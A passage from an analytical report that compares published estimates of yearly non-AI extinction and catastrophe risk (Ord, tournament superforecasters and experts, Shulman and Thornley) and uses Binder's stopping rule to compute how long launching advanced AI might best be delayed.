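| 2008 Oxford survey | Extinction | 92 years | Conference participants, median | 19%, including 5% for AI | 0.17% |
| Superforecasters, causes added | Extinction | 78 years | Tournament medians | 0.09% | 0.0012% |
| Superforecasters, total without AI | Extinction | 78 years | Tournament medians | 1%, including 0.38% for AI | 0.0080% |
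| Experts, causes added | Extinction | 78 years | Tournament medians | 1.55% | 0.020% |
| Experts, total without AI | Extinction | 78 years | Tournament medians | 6%, including 3% for AI | 0.040% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | Over 10% of people dead within five years | 78 years | Tournament medians, causes added | 5.8% | 0.076% |
| Experts, catastrophe | Over 10% of people dead within five years | 78 years | Tournament medians, causes added | 12% | 0.16% |
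| Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion deaths from nuclear war, or ruin by engineered pandemic | 100 years | Chosen from published estimates | 7.9% | 0.082% |
| The 0.1% convention | Extinction | One year | Binder's assumption, also in the *Stern Review* | 0.1% a year | 0.1% |

Ord said only that total risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as now. The row for that case assumes that the non-AI part doubles too.

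### Gaps that come from the definition

Two estimates of annual risk can differ by a factor of a hundred just because they count different events. In the nuclear chain, the same chance of war gives 0.3% a year if every large war counts as the loss and 0.003% if only a war with permanent effects does. The superforecasters' answers differ almost as much, at 0.076% a year for a catastrophe and 0.0012% for extinction.

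Some gaps in the table arise instead because the estimates cover different dangers. The bound from the survival record is about 80 times lower than Ord's full rate, but it covers only natural hazards, and Ord's own estimate for those is about a tenth of the bound, so the two don't conflict. Leaving out engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks also lowers Ord's full rate by a factor of 28, from 0.091% to 0.0032% a year, so two people who agree on every line of his table could still report very different rates.

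Definitions explain only part of that second gap, however. Leaving out unforeseen dangers because nobody can estimate them amounts to estimating them at zero. This omission favours a longer wait in a delay model, even though it may look cautious.

Similar estimates can also cover different risks. The superforecasters' 0.0012% a year almost equals the bound on natural extinction, but four-fifths of their figure comes from nuclear weapons, which played no part in the 200,000-year record behind that bound. Ord's annual rate is also nearly the same as Shulman and Thornley's. But Shulman and Thornley give nuclear war fifty times as much weight as Ord does, because they count wars from which humanity would recover. They also do not include unforeseen dangers.

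### Where matching definitions leave a gap

Ord counts every permanent ruin and the tournament counted only extinction, so his rates should be higher. The superforecasters' answers on catastrophe help to test whether this explains the whole difference. Their non-AI catastrophes come to 0.076% a year, so even if every one of them led to permanent ruin, the result would still be slightly below Ord's 0.091%. If one in ten did, it would be about 0.008%, some eleven times below his. To put the whole gap down to definition, one would have to believe that almost no civilisation that lost a tenth of its people could ever recover. (Ord's "world in chains" would be an exception.)

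The tournament's nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, more than five times Ord's 0.1%, even though Ord's figure covers a broader event over a longer period. A commenter under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* found this surprising, because many of the experts came from circles where Ord's book is well known. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% is close to Ord's.

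Estimates differ most for engineered pandemics. Among the estimates for biological risk that Williams lists, Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 0.01% chance of an irreversible collapse or worse within a century, while Ord gave 3.3%. They were estimating much the same event, so definitions can explain little of the 330-fold gap. Forecasters on Metaculus in 2021 put the chance that more than 95% of humanity would die by 2100 at 0.17%. Extinction requires more deaths, yet the tournament's biorisk experts gave it a probability six times as high.

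### Past evidence and reasoning about new weapons

Most of this remaining gap depends on how much people rely on the historical record to estimate future risk. Extrapolating from past bioterrorism to extinction gives a risk of 0.00014% a year. Ord, who reasoned about what future technology might allow, puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 0.034% a year, about 240 times as much. His estimate is a judgement about whether someone will successfully design a pathogen to kill everyone, which no one in the record has done.

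*The Extinction Tournament* argues that the same split explains why superforecasters and experts disagreed. The two groups gave similar answers where there was good historical data, such as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened, including a global nuclear war and a bioengineered pandemic.

The tournament's results support this only in part. For a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the biorisk experts' median estimate was 2.2 times the superforecasters' if the pathogen was natural and 2.6 times if it was engineered, so the disagreement was only slightly larger for the newer threat. For extinction, the ratio was about 6 for natural pathogens and 100 for engineered ones. The groups also gave fairly similar forecasts of events that might start a disaster. By 2050 the experts expected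 0.5 laboratory escapes that each killed at least 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected 0.68. For bioweapon attacks on that scale, the experts expected 3.4 and the superforecasters 2. So the groups disagree about the unfamiliar technology mainly when they estimate the chance that it kills nearly everybody.

On nuclear war, the superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear-armed states than the experts did, but a lower risk that anyone would use the weapons. The two groups disagreed more about the risk of extinction, which the Forecasting Research Institute suggests may reflect different views of nuclear winter rather than of the chance of conflict.

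With AI taken out of the totals, the two groups still differ much more on extinction than on catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. Subtracting AI from the superforecasters' 9.05% chance of catastrophe by 2100 leaves a risk of 0.094% a year, and subtracting it from the experts' 20% leaves 0.12%, which is only about 1.3 times as high. For extinction, the same subtraction leaves 0.0080% a year for the superforecasters and 0.040% for the experts, which is five times as high. The medians imply that about one non-AI catastrophe in twelve leads to extinction if the superforecasters are right, and one in three if the experts are.

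There is little evidence for either high or low estimates of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Rodriguez argued that extinction would require every separate group of survivors to die out, which makes a one-in-three chance look high for nuclear war. Nobody has done comparable work on an engineered disease that people keep releasing.

### Who answered, and how the answers were combined

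The groups also differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter who quoted the tournament's report. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and so readier to believe in unprecedented disasters. This guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The organisers could have done so by measuring participants' personalities or by recruiting equally busy academics from unrelated fields.

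Chance variation in who signed up probably explains less of the difference. A third commenter pointed out that the 95% confidence interval for each group's median extinction risk was narrow, with an upper limit only two to five times the lower one. These intervals show how precisely the organisers know the typical answer, not how unsure each forecaster was.

The estimates differ more when other forecasters answer the same question. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in summer 2022 the Metaculus community put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. Excluding AI, the two forecasts are 0.38% and 0.094% a year, a fourfold difference. The blog post suggests that one reason is that Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. Shulman and Thornley calculate a Metaculus forecast of 7.6% for engineered pathogens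 killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.8% from the superforecasters and 3% from the biorisk experts.

Estimates from the same people also differ depending on how they are calculated, because the medians for individual causes don't add up to the median for the total. Adding up the non-AI causes, rather than subtracting AI from the total, lowers the extinction rate sevenfold for superforecasters and twofold for experts. The difference is much smaller for catastrophe, where the superforecasters' figures are 0.076% and 0.094%.

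### How much the response of other people matters

Ord is unusual in saying how his estimate depends on human effort. The difference between his two cases, 0.091% and 0.18% a year, is small compared with most of the gaps above.

Williams considers it a limitation that the tournament's organisers asked for estimates that took everything into account, because each forecaster then had to guess which policies governments would adopt. Two forecasters who agreed about pathogens but not about politics would give different numbers, and nobody could tell why. Williams proposes asking forecasters for the risk under particular policies instead. For timing AI, the useful forecast would assume that governments have agreed to wait.

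### How Shulman and Thornley chose their figures

Policy analysts need risk estimates before these disputes are settled. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley needed one for *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, which argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. This suits their purpose because a government weighing the lives of its present citizens needs to know how likely they are to die, whether or not the survivors rebuild.

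They started from published estimates. For nuclear war they passed over Ord's 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe and used his 5% chance of a full-scale war within a century, on the assumption that such a war would kill 5 billion people. For engineered pandemics and AI they took his existential risks of 3% and 10%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each gives

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%

or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is about five-ninths of the world's population, they put an American's chance of dying this way within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

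They describe the 5% as roughly in line with other estimates and their own view of about 3%, but it is near the low end of the estimates they cite. Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year for a war between the United States and Russia would come to 32% over a century. The Metaculus forecast they quote, an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, would come to about 23% over a century if its rate continued. Martin Hellman's estimate for a war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century.

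A low estimate doesn't weaken their argument, because spending that is worthwhile at a minimum estimate is also worthwhile at a higher one. They write that the estimates need not be accurate, since it often suffices that the risk exceeds some low value, and they think it would be reckless to put the chance of nuclear war this century below 1%. They call 17% a minimum because it leaves out pandemics that would kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects.

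A delay model recommends too long a wait if it underestimates the non-AI hazard and too short a wait if it overestimates it, so neither error is safe. A model that counts only permanent loss would overestimate the hazard if it used Shulman and Thornley's figures, because most of their 0.082% a year comes from nuclear wars that Ord expects humanity to survive with its prospects intact. Replacing the 5% for nuclear war with Ord's 0.1% lowers the rate to 0.031%.

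### One model for every estimate

Binder's stopping rule says that people should launch when AI risk has fallen to *r*\* = *d*/(*k* + *d*), where *d* is the yearly non-AI hazard and *k* is the rate at which research reduces AI risk. If the risk starts at *r*₀, it reaches that level after *t* years, where

*r*₀ exp(−*kt*) = *d*/(*k* + *d*)

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives the best wait:

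*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln[*r*₀(*k* + *d*)/*d*]

The next table applies this formula to every rate, with a starting AI risk of 10%. The waits were calculated for this report and don't appear in the sources. AI risk falls by about 10% a year (*k* = 0.1) in the third column and about 63% a year (*k* = 1) in the last.

| Estimate | Non-AI rate per year | Best wait, *k* = 0.1 | Best wait, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
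| Nuclear chain, stopping at war | 0.3% | 12 years | 3.5 years |
| Ord, if people do no more than now | 0.18% | 17 years | 4.0 years |
| 2008 Oxford survey | 0.17% | 18 years | 4.1 years |
| Experts, catastrophe | 0.16% | 19 years | 4.2 years |
| The 0.1% convention | 0.1% | 23 years | 4.6 years |
| Ord, all non-AI causes | 0.091% | 24 years | 4.7 years |
| Shulman and Thornley | 0.082% | 25 years | 4.8 years |
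| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.076% | 26 years | 4.9 years |
| Experts, total without AI | 0.040% | 32 years | 5.5 years |
| Ord, without unforeseen and other human-made risks | 0.037% | 33 years | 5.6 years |
| Experts, causes added | 0.020% | 39 years | 6.2 years |
| Superforecasters, total without AI | 0.0080% | 48 years | 7.1 years |
| Ord, also without engineered pandemics | 0.0032% | 57 years | 8.0 years |
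| Nuclear chain | 0.003% | 58 years | 8.1 years |
| Superforecasters, causes added | 0.0012% | 68 years | 9.1 years |
| Survival record | 0.0011% | 68 years | 9.1 years |
| Past bioterrorism | 0.00014% | 89 years | 11.2 years |

The rows for the survival record, bioterrorism and nuclear war each cover one kind of danger, so their waits would be right only if nothing else threatened humanity. A starting AI risk of 20% would add about seven years to each wait in the third column and 0.7 years to each in the last.

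The highest rate is over 2,000 times the lowest, but the waits differ only sevenfold. When *d* is much smaller than *k*, the sum *k* + *d* is almost equal to *k*, and the formula becomes

*t*\* ≈ [ln(*r*₀*k*) − ln *d*]/*k*

The wait therefore depends on the logarithm of the hazard. Dividing *d* by ten adds ln(10)/*k* to the wait, which is 23 years at *k* = 0.1 and 2.3 years at *k* = 1. A hazard of 0.01% a year gives waits of 46 and 6.9 years, compared with 23 and 4.6 years at the conventional 0.1%. This is because a hazard a tenth as large means waiting until AI risk is also a tenth as large, and research that shrinks the risk by a constant proportion each year always takes the same time to cut it tenfold.

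When research reduces AI risk slowly, the same disagreement about the non-AI hazard leads to a much larger difference in the recommended delay. If AI risk fell by only 1% a year, the best wait would be about 10 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and 231 years at 0.01%. Waiting 231 years when the true hazard was 0.1% would give a 79% chance of success, compared with 90% for launching immediately.

When research cuts AI risk faster, using the wrong hazard rate lowers the chance of success by much less. Suppose that research cuts AI risk by 10% a year and that Ord's hazard rate of 0.091% a year is right. Someone who used the superforecasters' 0.0012% would wait 68 years instead of 24, which would lower the chance of success from 97.0% to 94.0%. If the superforecasters were right and people used Ord's rate, the chance would fall from 99.9% to 99.1%. Launching at once would give a 90% chance in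 either case.

Underestimating the hazard therefore does more harm here than overestimating it, so an undecided person should lean toward the higher estimate. Someone who gives equal odds to hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% should wait about 29 years, not 35, the midpoint of the delays recommended for each hazard. The average hazard is 0.055%, and most of that comes from the higher estimate.

### When one more year is worth it

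Few governments are choosing between 24 years and 68. A decision about next year needs only Binder's condition that waiting helps while the proportional gain in the chance of aligned AI exceeds *d*. If a year of research cuts the AI risk *r* by a fraction *f*, the chance of alignment rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r*(1 − *f*), a proportional gain of

*rf*/(1 − *r*)

The estimates that try to cover every non-AI danger of extinction, or more broadly of permanently ending humanity's prospects, range from 0.0012% to 0.18% a year. Another year of delay is justified under all of these estimates if the gain is above 0.18%, and under none of them if the gain is below 0.0012%. The table gives the gain for various AI risks and speeds of research, again from original calculations.

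| AI risk now | Falls by 0.1% a year | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 63% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10%, disputed | 1.0%, wait | 10%, wait | 63%, wait |
| 20% | 0.025%, disputed | 0.25%, wait | 2.5%, wait | 16%, wait |
| 10% | 0.011%, disputed | 0.11%, disputed | 1.1%, wait | 7.0%, wait |
| 1% | 0.0010%, launch | 0.010%, disputed | 0.10%, disputed | 0.64%, wait |
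| 0.1% | 0.0001%, launch | 0.0010%, launch | 0.010%, disputed | 0.063%, disputed |

In the disputed cells of the table, whether to wait depends on which hazard rate is right. For instance, if AI risk is 10% and falls by 1% a year, waiting passes the test at Ord's 0.091% but fails it at the 2008 survey's 0.17%. In the other cells, forecasters whose hazard rates differ by a factor of 150 would still make the same choice.

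McAleese put the rule in terms of size, that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks. The test shows how high it must be. Rearranging *kr*/(1 − *r*) > *d*, the same condition for a short wait, gives

*r*/*d* > (1 − *r*)/*k*

If AI risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting is worthwhile only if the AI risk is more than 9 times the yearly non-AI hazard. If research removes only 0.1% of it each year, the AI risk must be more than 900 times the hazard. At Ord's non-AI rate it is 110 times the hazard, so waiting is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. McAleese guesses that a year's work would cut AI risk from 50% to 49%, a relative reduction of 2%, which is higher than every rate in either table.

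A year of delay that doesn't reduce AI risk fails the test whenever the non-AI hazard is above zero, however dangerous the AI is. A pause that made AI more dangerous, for example by concentrating chips among careless developers, would fail even if that hazard were zero. In both cases, the person arguing for delay has to defend the value of the research or governance that the extra year would allow, and a better estimate of nuclear or pandemic risk wouldn't help.

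When research does reduce AI risk steadily, the dispute over the size of the non-AI hazard affects the decision to keep waiting only late in the delay. If a 10% AI risk falls by 10% a year, it reaches the highest disputed stopping point, 1.8%, after 17 years. Until then, the 2008 respondents, Ord, the experts and the superforecasters would all favour another year. They would begin to disagree in year 18, when forecasters would have 17 more years of evidence about pathogens and nuclear weapons.
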